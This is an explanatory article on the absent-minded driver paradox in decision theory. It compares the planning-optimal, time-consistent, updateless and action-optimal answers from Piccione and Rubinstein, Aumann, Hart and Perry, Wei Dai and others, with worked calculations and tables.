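# The Absent-Minded Driver problem and the claim that it has one correct answer

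## The driver's problem and why it was called a paradox

The absent-minded driver problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when he is unsure what will follow. A driver has to leave a highway at the second of two exits that look alike, and when he comes to an exit he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Before he sets out, he can work out the best way to act at an exit. Once he reaches one, he can do a calculation that seems equally sound and get a different answer, although he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein brought the problem to wide attention in 1997, and the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* ran a symposium on it that year. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since then over which answer is right and whether the problem as stated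 has one.

### The story and its payoffs

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. To get home, he must take the highway and turn off at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he cannot turn back and must continue to the end of the highway, where he can spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that he is absent-minded. At an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he cannot remember how many he has passed. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find it implausible to forget a single intersection imagine the seventeenth instead.

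The payoffs are utilities in the technical sense, so the driver ranks gambles by their average payoff. An even chance of home or the disastrous area is worth 2 to him, and he would choose it over a guaranteed night in the motel.

The intersections are X and Y, in the order the driver reaches them, and p is the probability that he continues at any intersection he reaches. Piccione and Rubinstein mostly report the chance of exiting, so their "exit with probability 1/3" is p = 2/3.

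The driver may not use any outside device, such as a mark on the dashboard, to keep track of where he is. He knows the layout, the payoffs and his own failing, but not his position. He need not have forgotten anything, since Piccione and Rubinstein also allow for a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but cannot infer from the pictures that this is the seventeenth. They credit another reading to the mathematician John Isbell, writing in 1957, in which the decision-maker is an organisation. Its agents share the same interests and act at different moments, and they all carry the same simple instruction because communication is difficult. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, had already given a similar reason for studying strategies of this type, namely that a "player" may be a team whose members cannot communicate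 adequately during the play. The set-up seems much less far-fetched on that reading, because nobody forgets anything.

### What the driver can and cannot plan

Game theorists draw such a problem as a tree. At each branching point, either the decision-maker acts or chance intervenes, and each path through the tree is one way events could unfold. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the decision-maker cannot tell apart. Because he knows only which information set he is in, a strategy gives him one rule for each set, which he applies every time he reaches it. The driver's tree has two decision points, X and Y, which form a single information set. He therefore cannot follow the obvious plan of continuing at X and exiting at Y, because it requires different actions at points he cannot tell apart.

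Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953. A player has perfect recall if at each of his moves he remembers everything he previously knew and did. Piccione and Rubinstein make this exact by defining a decision-maker's *experience* at a point: the sequence of information sets he has met and actions he has taken, ending with his current information set. Recall is perfect if all the points in each information set have the same experience, and *imperfect* otherwise. If D is the driver's information set, his experience is (D) at X and (D, continue, D) at Y. These experiences differ, but he cannot tell X from Y, so by the time he reaches Y he has forgotten that he already made a choice.

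Most forgetting in game theory is milder than this. Piccione and Rubinstein give the examples of a decision-maker who sees the result of a chance move but no longer remembers it when he has to act, and another who forgets which way he turned at the start. Both have forgotten which path through the game tree they are on. The driver cannot tell X from Y, which are on the same path because he has to go through X to reach Y. Piccione and Rubinstein call this form of imperfect recall, in which someone cannot distinguish two points on a single path, *absentmindedness*.

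The idea was already forty years old when it got its name in 1997. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, trace it to Kuhn's definition of a game, which did not allow a course of play to cross the same information set more than once. Isbell dropped this requirement in 1957. He called the games that meet it linear and the wider class nonlinear. Alpern studied the wider class again in 1988 under the name "repetitive games".

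The driver's options depend on whether he may randomise and when he does so. A *pure strategy* fixes one action for each information set, so the driver has only two, always continue and always exit. A *mixed strategy* is a lottery over pure strategies, which the player draws once before he starts. A *behavioural strategy* fixes a probability for each action at each information set, and the player randomises when he gets there. Piccione and Rubinstein add that an absentminded player randomises independently, with the same probabilities, each time he reaches the same information set. A driver who adopts p = 1/2 tosses a coin at X, and if he gets to Y he tosses it again.

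Under perfect recall, the choice between these two ways of randomising hardly matters. By Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper (2025) state it, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that gives the same probability of reaching each point of the tree. (Kuhn proved that perfect recall is sufficient, and Thompson added in a memorandum that it is necessary.) For the driver, the two ways give different results. If he tosses a fair coin in the bar to choose between always continuing and always exiting, he ends up at the motel half the time and in the disastrous area the other half, so he never gets home and his average payoff is 1/2. If he instead tosses the coin at each intersection, he exits at X on half of his trips, exits at Y and gets home on a quarter, and passes both on the remaining quarter, for an average of 1.25.

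### Why randomising at each exit can help

Randomising normally doesn't help someone who decides alone, although it can help a player in a contest keep an opponent guessing. For a lone decision-maker, the value of a lottery over plans is the average of the plans' values, which cannot exceed the value of the best plan. Isbell showed that randomising at each information set doesn't help either, provided that there is no absentmindedness. An absentminded decision-maker can sometimes do better by randomising in this way than by following any pure strategy.

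Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof that, in a problem without absentmindedness, some pure strategy pays at least as much as any given random one. No course of events passes through the same information set more than once, so the expected payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of the probabilities of the actions there, with weights that do not depend on those probabilities. The decision-maker maximizes this payoff by putting all the probability on the action with the largest weight. If he does this at one information set after another, he ends with a pure strategy and has never lowered his expected payoff.

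In any decision problem with absentmindedness, some path passes through the same information set twice and requires a different action each time. Suppose the end of that path has a payoff of 1 and every other ending has a payoff of 0. A pure strategy always gets 0, because it takes the same action on both visits. A behavioural strategy that gives every action a positive probability sometimes reaches the end of the path, so its expected payoff is higher than that of any pure strategy. The driver's route home is such a path, because he must continue once and exit once.

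Whether randomizing helps in an absentminded problem depends on the payoffs, so Isbell's result does not guarantee a gain in every case. If the motel were worth 2 to the driver instead of 1, his best policy would be to continue every time, and the coin would not help him.

### The plan made in the bar

In the bar the driver knows that he will arrive at X. He then exits there with probability 1 − p and gets 0. With probability p(1 − p) he continues at X and exits at Y, which pays 4, and with probability p² he continues at both, which pays 1. The average payoff of a policy p is therefore

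V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

Isbell's word "nonlinear" fits because of the squared term, which arises because the driver can apply the same rule twice on one trip. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an online reference entry, uses the same calculation. At p = 2/3 the driver ends in the disastrous area on three trips in nine, at home on two and at the motel on four, for an average of 4/3. That beats the 1 he would get by always continuing and the 1.25 he would get from a fair coin. Finding the best plan before he leaves is ordinary calculus. The dispute is over how far the result should guide him once he is on the road.

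### The same plan at an intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein first present the paradox without any randomising. The driver has only two plans, always exiting, which pays 0, and always continuing, which pays 1, so he resolves to continue. When he comes to an intersection, he knows that his plan takes him past both and that they look the same to him, so he concludes that the probability α that this one is X is 1/2. If he exits now, he has an even chance of reaching the disastrous area or home, for an expected payoff of 2. If he continues as planned, he reaches the motel, which pays 1. The plan that was best in the bar now seems to be worth half as much as exiting.

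The revised plan is also unstable. The driver may realize that anyone who reasons as he does would have exited at the first opportunity. He must therefore still be at X, where exiting gives the worst outcome, so he should continue after all. But if he is the kind of driver who continues, he is equally likely to be at either intersection, and exiting looks better again.

Letting the driver toss a coin to decide whether to exit does not remove the paradox. A driver with a coin would not have planned always to continue, however, so one might suspect that the trouble comes from denying him one. Piccione and Rubinstein do not accept that the version without randomising is a lesser one. Replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they argue that rationality is always a matter of choosing well from a given set of alternatives, and they see no reason why that set must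 include random devices. They think the paradox has its full force without them.

Let the driver adopt p = 2/3 in the bar and then come to an intersection. With probability α he is at X, the whole trip lies ahead of him, and a policy p is worth what it was worth in the bar. With probability 1 − α he is at Y, where he has one choice left, and the policy is worth p + 4(1 − p). Taking the two together, he maximises

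α[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[p + 4(1 − p)].

The slope of this expression is α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α), which is zero at

p = (7α − 3)/(6α).

When α is below 3/7, the formula gives a negative number and the best he can do is exit for certain. The formula gives his planned 2/3 only when α = 1, so he keeps to his plan only if he is sure that he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable in a man who knows that he drives on two times in three. They find it natural for him to think Y two-thirds as likely as X, because he gets to Y on two-thirds of his trips. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so α = 3/5. The formula then gives p = 1/3, which means that a driver who planned to exit one time in three now prefers to exit two times in three.

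The size of the disagreement is easier to see with a few policies side by side.

| Policy | Average payoff as judged in the bar | Average payoff as judged at an intersection, with α = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always exit (p = 0) | 0 | 1.6 |
| p = 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| p = 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| Always continue (p = 1) | 1 | 1 |

At the intersection, the driver calculates that switching from 2/3 to 1/3 gains him 0.2. But he calculated in the bar that a driver who always followed 1/3 would average a third of a unit less per trip than one who followed 2/3, and would do no better than one who always went on to the motel.

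Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, make a small slip in retelling the problem. They use the same α of 0.6 and conclude that the driver will be tempted to leave the highway with probability 1. Leaving for certain is worth 1.6, which is more than the 1 he gets by continuing at every exit, but the plan he already has is also worth 1.6, and p = 1/3 is worth more. On Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, he is therefore tempted to exit more often than he planned, but not always.

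The calculation at the intersection makes two assumptions. The first is that if the driver is at X, the new p also governs his behaviour at Y, which means he is resetting his policy for the rest of the trip. The second is that α stays at 3/5, the value that belongs to the old plan, while p varies. But if he really continued one time in three, Y would be only a third as likely as X, α would be 3/4, and the best p under the formula would be 1/2. That would change α again. The reasoning is circular, as it was for the driver without a coin, but here recalculating leaves p unchanged when p = 4/9.

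Philosophers dispute whether α should be 3/5. The main alternative, which Piccione and Rubinstein also find reasonable, is α = 2/3. The best policy at the intersection is then p = 5/12, so the planned p = 2/3 is not optimal with either value of α.

Piccione and Rubinstein add an example in which random devices are available but the best plan doesn't use them. A decision-maker goes left or right at an information set that he may pass through twice, and then left or right at another. Three lefts pay 1. Left, then right, then right pays 3, and everything else pays 0. He cannot reliably get the 3, because it requires different actions on two visits that he cannot tell apart. Randomising gets him there too seldom, so the best plan is always to go left, for a payoff of 1. At the first information set, however, he thinks it equally likely that this is his first visit or his second. If it is his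 second, going right twice from here pays 3, so that course seems to be worth 1.5, more than the 1 he gets by going left. The conflict can therefore arise even when randomising is allowed and the best plan doesn't require it.

### Why this is not ordinary time inconsistency

People often abandon plans without any paradox. Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* when someone judges it best at the outset but comes to prefer another course while carrying it out. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the usual cases to either a change in tastes or new information about the world. Someone who resolves on Sunday to give up smoking may want a cigarette on Monday more than he wants to quit. A motorist may change his route after hearing that the bridge ahead is closed.

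The driver wants to get home and avoid the motel exactly as much as he did in the bar, and he has learned nothing new about the road. He already knew that he would come to at least one intersection and that it would look like this one. All that has changed is that he now has to act on his plan. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, similarly describes a driver who may wish to change her choice when she has received no information "apart from the mere fact that she was called upon to act".

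This is odder than what happens with milder forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein show that someone who sees the result of a chance move, and will have forgotten it by the time of a later choice, can also want to change his plan for that choice. He wants to change it because he still remembers the result, while his original plan had to treat his later self as ignorant of it. The driver at an intersection has no such extra information. If anything, he knows less than he did in the bar, where he at least knew where he was.

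The driver's beliefs have still changed, however. In the bar he was certain that both intersections lay ahead, and now he gives a probability of 2/5 to having passed one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, point out that with absentmindedness probabilities may change even when no new information arrives. Their example is a passenger who has nothing to decide, in a car that continues with probability 1/2 at X and again at Y. Before the start, the chance that the car will leave at X is 1/2. If the passenger finds himself at an intersection and counts possibilities as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does, he thinks it twice as likely that he is at X as at Y. The chance that the car leaves at X has then fallen to 1/3, although he has received no new information.

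Milano and Perea reject the assumption that the driver learns nothing on reaching an exit, which they call the "no news assumption" and find throughout the earlier literature. They argue that seeing an exit rules out the possibility that he has already turned off at X and is on the road to the disastrous area. If they are right, the driver has a reason to revise his beliefs that the usual telling of the story leaves out. Whether he then has a reason to change his plan is a separate question, on which they disagree with most other papers.

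### The two principles

Piccione and Rubinstein attribute the paradox to a conflict between two principles of rational choice that both sound almost self-evident. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal strategy need not reconsider it when carrying it out, unless his information or preferences have changed. The driver's have not, so he should keep to his plan. The second is that a person should always choose whatever has the highest expected payoff given his current beliefs. At an intersection, the driver has definite beliefs about where he is, and he departs from his plan when he maximises his expected payoff given those beliefs.

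Under perfect recall these principles never conflict, so nobody had needed to choose between them before. In that case, a strategy is optimal at the outset if and only if the decision-maker could not improve on it at any information set he actually reaches. Theorists could therefore treat "best beforehand" and "best at each step" as equivalent, and could leave open when exactly a decision takes place. For the driver, the equivalence fails in both directions. He would want to change the only optimal plan, p = 2/3, on reaching an intersection, and the only policy he would not want to change there, p = 4/9, is not optimal.

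Expected-payoff reasoning commonly rests on Leonard Savage's account of decision under uncertainty, in which a state of the world holds or fails regardless of what the agent does. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that "being at the second intersection" is not a state of that kind. The driver gets to Y only by continuing at X, under the policy he is now assessing. Milano and Perea add that the two possibilities do not exclude each other in the usual way, because any trip that reaches Y has also passed through X. Savage's account therefore does not cover the driver's uncertainty. This is a reason to examine the calculation made at the intersection closely, but not yet to reject it, since the driver is plainly uncertain where he is and a theory of rational choice ought to help him decide. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) make the related point that when the familiar properties of equilibrium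 break down in games of imperfect recall, the failure is more than a technical inconvenience and reflects a lack of clarity in the concepts.

### The answers on offer

Milano and Perea report that most of the literature points to a continuation probability of 2/3, though its defenders argue for it in different ways. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, grant that the driver weighs different considerations in the bar and on the road, but deny that this creates a paradox or inconsistency. Gilboa would reformulate the problem so that no path crosses an information set twice. Wei Dai, in a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, favours updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that was best from the starting point and does not revise it on later evidence. The other figures come from analyses in which the driver may reconsider at the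 intersection, and these differ on what he should believe there.

| Chance of continuing, p | What the answer rests on | Who puts it forward |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | The driver keeps to the plan, or chooses only his present turn and takes his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed | Aumann, Hart and Perry; Gilboa; Wei Dai |
| 4/9 | The driver reviews his policy for the rest of the trip and adopts the one that survives its own review | Piccione and Rubinstein, as the only time-consistent policy |
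| About 0.53 | The driver updates his beliefs over final destinations paired with times | Milano and Perea |
| None | Several analyses are reasonable, and theory cannot pick one of them | Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply |

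## The view that the driver should keep to the plan

The simplest answer is that the driver should follow the plan he made in the bar and continue with probability 2/3 at any intersection he comes to. If he has forgotten the figure, he can work it out again, because he still knows the layout and the payoffs, and the calculation does not require him to know where he is.

### The case for the plan

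In the bar, the driver decided what he would do on reaching an exit without knowing which exit it was, and he is now in that situation. Defenders of the plan usually add that he has learned nothing since he set out. That premise is disputable, but the argument does not need it. Even if seeing an exit gives him new information, he allowed for that in advance, because the plan applies only when he sees an exit.

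He also has only one rule to choose. Any reasoning that leads him to exit more often at Y would have led him to do the same at X, where he had the same information and reasoned the same way. If he changes his mind at one intersection, he therefore changes how he drives at both, and the formula from the bar, V(p) = 4p − 3p², already gives the average payoff of every such change. By Arbital's figures, a driver who reviews his policy at each exit and settles on p = 4/9 averages about 1.19 per trip, compared with 1.33 for one who keeps to the plan. Both drivers have the same preferences and information, and they could have foreseen the difference before they left.

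A driver who re-evaluates his plan on the road can also be exploited. On Piccione and Rubinstein's figures, he should be willing at an intersection to pay up to 0.2 to exchange his planned coin for one with p = 1/3, although in the bar he would have considered that exchange a loss. Schwarz (2008), in the draft paper *The Absentminded Driver*, notes that someone could charge such a driver for switching coins, or profit by buying a coin from him and selling it back once its value to him has changed. This point carries less weight than the average payoffs, because those who want the driver to revise his plan also have a betting argument.

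A driver who values his plan differently once he is on the road does not necessarily have a reason to abandon it. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the driver's evaluation changes, because his circumstances have changed in a way he expected all along. But he argues that the danger of reneging is only apparent, and he considers this diagnosis close to that of Aumann, Hart and Perry.

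### Wei Dai's complaint

In a 2009 forum post, Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, asked why professional decision theorists had not given this answer. His example was Aumann, Hart and Perry, who worked out the planning-optimal policy and then proposed a separate, more complicated test for use at the intersections, under which the driver chooses only his present turn. Wei Dai wondered why they had not told the driver to remember or recompute the planning-optimal policy and carry it out, an option he said "they never bothered to argue against".

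He did not want to explain this by calling them crazy (Robert Aumann has a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory), so he offered some guesses. The solution may be too obvious to publish. It leaves out the probability of being at X, which intuitively ought to matter. Perhaps the three wanted an account of rationality for human beings, who would find the solution alien, rather than for an artificial agent that can modify itself to use any decision theory. Because Aumann specialises in game theory, a game-theoretic solution may have looked more natural to him than it is. They were also treating a single case of time inconsistency, not looking for one solution to all the related puzzles.

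A commenter on the post doubted that the solution is alien, since many people would probably endorse 2/3 intuitively. The same commenter recalled that Aumann, Hart and Perry dismiss the idea that an agent chooses for every identical mind. Wei Dai answered that their objection was to Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning, which leads to 4/9, and not to the plan. Even so, the objection suggests a reason for wanting a separate test. Someone who thinks that the driver's choice at one exit cannot affect his choice at the other will want to know what the driver should do at the current exit, and that does not follow directly from the average payoff of a policy for both.

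### The updateless calculation

Updateless decision theory represents an agent as a function, S, that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action. A *world program* represents the agent's situation, calls S wherever the agent has to decide, and computes the payoff. McAllister's more formal restatement, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), requires one to specify the inputs S might receive, the outputs it might return, the ways each program might run, and a utility function.

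For the driver, Wei Dai writes a program with two random strings, i and j, which play the part of the coin tosses at X and Y. It runs as follows:

1. Call S with i. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0.
2. Otherwise, call S with j. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 4.
3. Otherwise, the payoff is 1.

S receives only a random string, so it cannot tell one call from the other. This is how the program represents absentmindedness. S then computes which pattern of answers gives the highest payoff, averaged over all possible values of i and j.

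Suppose that each string is the roll of a die, and that S returns "exit" on a 1 or a 2. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, the driver exits at X in 12 and gets nothing, gets home in 8 for a payoff of 4 each, and reaches the motel in 16 for a payoff of 1 each. The total is 48, or 4/3 per trip. If S exits only on a 1, or on a 1, 2 or 3, the total falls to 45 and the average to 1.25. Wei Dai's solution likewise returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs, so the probability of continuing is p = 2/3. This probability is a property of the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, not of any single string. In UDT1.1, the later of the two versions that McAllister describes, the agent chooses that whole mapping at once.

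If the driver has no random device, the strings are removed and S must return the same answer to both calls. The program then cannot reach the payoff of 4, and S returns "continue" for a payoff of 1. The method therefore also gives an answer in Piccione and Rubinstein's version without a coin.

The theory is called "updateless" because it leaves out the step of updating on observations. Ordinarily, an agent who observes something discards the possibilities it rules out, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and chooses what is best given those. An updateless agent instead evaluates patterns of answers over the whole program, from its first line. This calculation is the same in the bar, at X and at Y, so the driver cannot come to disagree with the plan he made in the bar.

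Another commenter suspected that this would work only in simple cases, and described a case in which the driver learns something on the way. A billboard at a T-junction shows the day's menu at his favourite restaurant. He turns left or right depending on whether he likes it, and each road then has two intersections. All four intersections look alike. The commenter thought that once the driver had acted on the menu, he should no longer recalculate the original plan. But a plan assigns actions to observations, so it can include "turn right if the menu is good", and the best plan takes into account what lies on each road. The method can handle the billboard if the driver recomputes from the beginning of the trip and not from the junction.

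### A Newcomb-like problem with no predictor

In the Arbital entry, which he last updated in August 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky places the driver's problem in a family named after Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the boxes, yet people who take only the closed box come away richer. Yudkowsky says that in this family of decision problems, a choice correlates with something other than its physical consequences.

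Nobody predicts what the driver will do, so if his way of reasoning does badly, he has nobody else to blame. This removes a common complaint about Newcomb's problem, that a strange being has arranged to reward irrational people. The driver's choices at X and Y match because he has the same information and reasons the same way at both, and he has the same information only because his memory fails. Yudkowsky suggests amnesia or limited storage space as the cause, and remarks that any problem such an agent encounters is of its own making.

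Yudkowsky uses the name *logical decision theory* for theories on which an agent takes account of such correlations. An agent of this kind gets 2/3 from the same sum as a driver in the bar who has never heard of decision theory. Yudkowsky finds it strange to suppose that the reasonable answer could differ from the best policy, or that one should need a different line of reasoning to reach it. He contrasts this agent with one who thinks that if he is already at Y, he can change his policy without affecting the chance that he got there. (His entry has a slip at this point. It gives the driver who planned 2/3 a 3/5 chance of being at the second intersection, but its own odds of 3 to 2 make that the chance of being at the first.)

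To get 2/3, the driver has to treat his two choices as one and also value them from the start of the trip, however far along he may be. Schwarz works out what happens if the driver assumes that he will toss the same coin at both intersections but averages over where he might be, weighting each intersection by how often he visits it. The driver then prefers p ≈ 0.53, which brings him about 1.28 per trip by the formula from the bar.

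### The probability that the plan leaves out

The driver should continue at X and exit at Y, so it matters a great deal to him which intersection he is at. It seems odd that a theory of what he should do there makes no use of the probability that he is at X. Wei Dai conceded this in the discussion under his post. He wanted a general method that gives the right decisions and, if possible, also makes sense as an account of belief. He wrote that updateless decision theory works, but that "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying" because it neither computes nor uses the probability of being at X.

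Some commenters replied that the probability cannot help the driver choose a policy, because it depends on the policy. This argument is weaker than it seems, because one can solve for the probability and the policy together, as the analyses that give 4/9 and 0.53 do.

A better reply is that the driver can use the updateless calculation for many of the purposes for which he would want the probability. Suppose that at every intersection someone offers him a bet that wins him 1 cent if he is at X and costs him 1.2 cents if he is at Y, stakes too small to affect his driving. With the bet added to the world program, a driver with p = 2/3 who always accepts wins 1 cent on every trip and loses 1.2 cents on two trips in three, for an average gain of 0.2 cents per trip. He would break even if the possible loss were 1.5 cents. A driver who believed α = 3/5 would break even at the same odds, although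 the calculation used no belief about his location. However, it only shows him how to bet, and Wei Dai's worry was about what he should believe.

Schwarz argues in a draft that the calculation at the intersection agrees with the plan if the driver has halfer credence, which leaves the probability of each whole trip as it was in the bar. With p = 2/3, the driver turns off at X on a third of his trips and goes on to Y on the other two-thirds. At an intersection, he gives 1/3 to being at X and about to turn off. He divides the remaining 2/3 equally between being at X and about to continue, and being at Y. His probability of being at X is therefore 2/3. His chances of ending in the disastrous area, at home and at the motel are still 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9, so the policy is still worth 4/3 to him. Schwarz shows that the two calculations agree for every value of p.

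To produce this agreement, Schwarz has to do more than set α at 2/3, which gives p = 5/12 in Piccione and Rubinstein's formula. He also changes what the driver believes about the coin. The driver gives probability 2/3 to being at X, split equally between turning off and continuing. A serious drawback is that, conditional on being at X, he must then think he has an even chance of continuing, although he knows that the coin he is about to toss is weighted two to one in favour of continuing. Schwarz's later paper, *Lost memories and useless coins*, no longer relies only on halfer credence. It pairs halfer and thirder credence with evidential and causal decision theory, and finds that each of the four combinations leads to a different solution. A more drastic way to defend the plan is to deny that "I am at X" is a proper event with a probability.

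### The best rule and the rational act

Someone who thinks the driver should revise his plan can accept that continuing with probability 2/3 is the best rule to adopt. If the driver could fit his car with a device that continued at each exit with that probability, he should do so before leaving. But he has no such device, so he still has to decide what to do when he reaches an exit. It is not obviously rational to follow a rule at that point just because it was the best one to adopt beforehand.

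In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983, a person would gain by intending to do something but not by doing it. A billionaire offers him a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make him painfully ill for a day. He need not drink it, and if he has the intention, the money will be in his account before the afternoon. By then he has nothing to gain from drinking. Many philosophers conclude that drinking would be irrational, and that someone who foresees this cannot rationally form the intention. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suspected that decision theorists see the driver's problem similarly. In the commenter's view, they have already accepted that rational agents lose in some problems and would bind themselves in advance if they could, so one more example gives them little reason to change their definition of rationality.

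Unlike Kavka's drinker, who knows when he picks up the glass that drinking will leave him worse off, the driver never knows this about his plan. He has a calculation on which the plan looks worse, and the dispute is about whether that calculation is sound.

Updateless decision theorists go further and deny that the driver faces two separate questions. If his decision procedure returns the same answer at both intersections, then in settling what to do now he also settles the rule. Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply to the symposium, divide the papers by two questions of interpretation, one of which is whether a decision-maker can control his behaviour on later occasions. Updateless decision theorists hold that he can, and that he can control his behaviour on earlier occasions too. A causal decision theorist will not accept this, because it means that a driver at Y must think of himself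 as also settling what he already did at X.

They also ask whether there is a planning stage before the driver sets out. The updateless view does not depend on one, because a driver who woke up at the wheel, with no memory of any bar, could still work out which policy is best as judged from the start of the road.

### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping to plans without claiming that a choice can settle what one did earlier. He wrote about what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls dynamic choice problems, in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems to suit his concerns. An agent who uses what McClennen called *sophisticated choice* predicts what he will want later and adopts only a plan he will then be willing to carry out. McClennen contrasted this with *resolute choice*, in which the agent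 adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it. If the driver expects to review his whole policy on the road, sophisticated choice leads him to continue with probability 4/9 at each intersection, for an average payoff of about 1.19 per trip, while resolute choice gives him an average of 4/3.

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, disputes the standard theory of rational choice, in which only future consequences count. He argues that under this theory people can treat a rule only as a "maxim", never as a real constraint on their choices, and so must settle for a second-best outcome.

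In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Adrian Piper explains McClennen's view that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve, despite their conflicting preferences, where resolute choice gives the best outcome for the person as a whole. According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when he acts on it. McClennen thinks it can be, because planning saves resources that the agent values at both times. An agent wastes these resources if he keeps reversing his decisions or uses them to bind himself in advance.

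Resolve should come more easily to the driver than to most people, because his tastes have not changed and he has no temptation to overcome. But his plan may not meet McClennen's condition. If he values policies by the trip, or has Schwarz's halfer beliefs, then 2/3 is still the best policy when he gets to an intersection, and he can defend it there as well as in the bar. If he instead averages over the intersections he visits, Schwarz's formula for that case gives an expected payoff at an intersection of 1.6 for a settled policy of 2/3 and about 1.64 for a settled policy of 4/9. The difference is small, but it favours the policy that does worse per trip. Resolute choice therefore supports the plan only if the driver has a reason, at the intersection, to keep valuing policies by the trip.

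## The view that the driver decides only the present turn

Aumann, Hart and Perry also conclude that the driver should continue with probability 2/3, but they do not ask him to value policies by the trip or to stand by a resolution he made in the bar. They let him begin from his beliefs about where he is, but dispute how much he is deciding. In their view, a driver at an intersection decides only that turn and has to take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. In an early abstract of *The Absent-Minded Driver*, they called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", which they changed to "questionable" in the December 1996 revision.

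### What the driver controls at an intersection

The argument rests on two observations, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. First, a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there, not at the other, "where he isn't". Second, he knows that since he cannot tell the intersections apart, "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other".

Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, which changed the driver's answer from 2/3 to 1/3, used a single p for his present turn and, if he was at X, for his later turn at Y. Aumann, Hart and Perry reject that step. They argue that the driver cannot decide both turns at X, because he will have forgotten his decision by the time he gets to Y. Deciding both, they wrote, would take a "mysterious psychic process".

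The calculation therefore needs two numbers, p for the present intersection and q for the other one. The driver holds q fixed and looks for the best p. But he also knows that he reasons in the same way at both intersections, so he can accept an answer only if p equals q. A rule that meets both conditions is *action-optimal*. Piccione and Rubinstein had already examined this test in their original paper and shown that the optimal plan passes it. They called it the "modified multiselves approach" because it treats one person's choices on separate occasions as if separate selves made them.

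### The condition and its solution

Suppose the driver continues with probability q at the other intersection, whichever that is. He reaches X on every trip and Y on a fraction q of them. Aumann, Hart and Perry use thirder credence, which gives a probability of 1/(1+q) that he is now at X and q/(1+q) that he is at Y.

If he is at X and continues with probability p, he gets nothing unless he goes on to Y, where his other rule brings him 4 with probability 1 − q and 1 with probability q. His prospects at X are therefore worth p(4 − 3q). If he is at Y, he gets 1 by continuing and 4 by exiting, so his prospects there are worth 4 − 3p. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

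[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q) = [4p + 4q − 6pq]/(1 + q).

For any fixed q, this is a straight line in p with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). When q is below 2/3, the line rises and the driver does best to continue for certain. When q is above 2/3, it falls and he does best to exit for certain. In both cases, his best p at this intersection differs from q, his probability of continuing at the other. When q is 2/3, the line is flat and every p is equally good, including p = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore the only action-optimal rule.

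| Chance of continuing at the other exit, q | Probability that this is X | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

A driver who follows the 2/3 rule is thus indifferent about the turn in front of him, so he has no positive reason to toss a coin weighted two to one rather than some other coin. The argument for 2/3 is that he would have a reason to depart from any other rule if he used it at both intersections. Randomised equilibria in game theory generally involve the same indifference, and some people find it unsatisfying there too.

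The formula also shows where the gain of 0.2 that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver expected from switching to 1/3 comes from. If he is at Y, the switch raises his expected payoff from 2 to 3. If he is at X and changes only the present turn, it lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 2/3. He is at Y with probability 2/5 and at X with probability 3/5, so these effects cancel. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver assumes that at X he is also changing the turn at Y. Exiting more often at Y makes up for half of the loss, so his expected payoff falls only to 1. He therefore counts the benefit of exiting at Y twice, once as his present turn and once as a future turn. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether he controls the future turn.

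### Why the best plan always passes

Multiplying the slope of the line by 1 + q gives 4 − 6q, which is also the slope at p = q of the payoff that the driver calculated in the bar, V(p) = 4p − 3p². The two expressions match for any payoffs. If the payoffs at the first exit, the second exit and the motel are a, b and c, both expressions equal (b − a) + 2(c − b)q.

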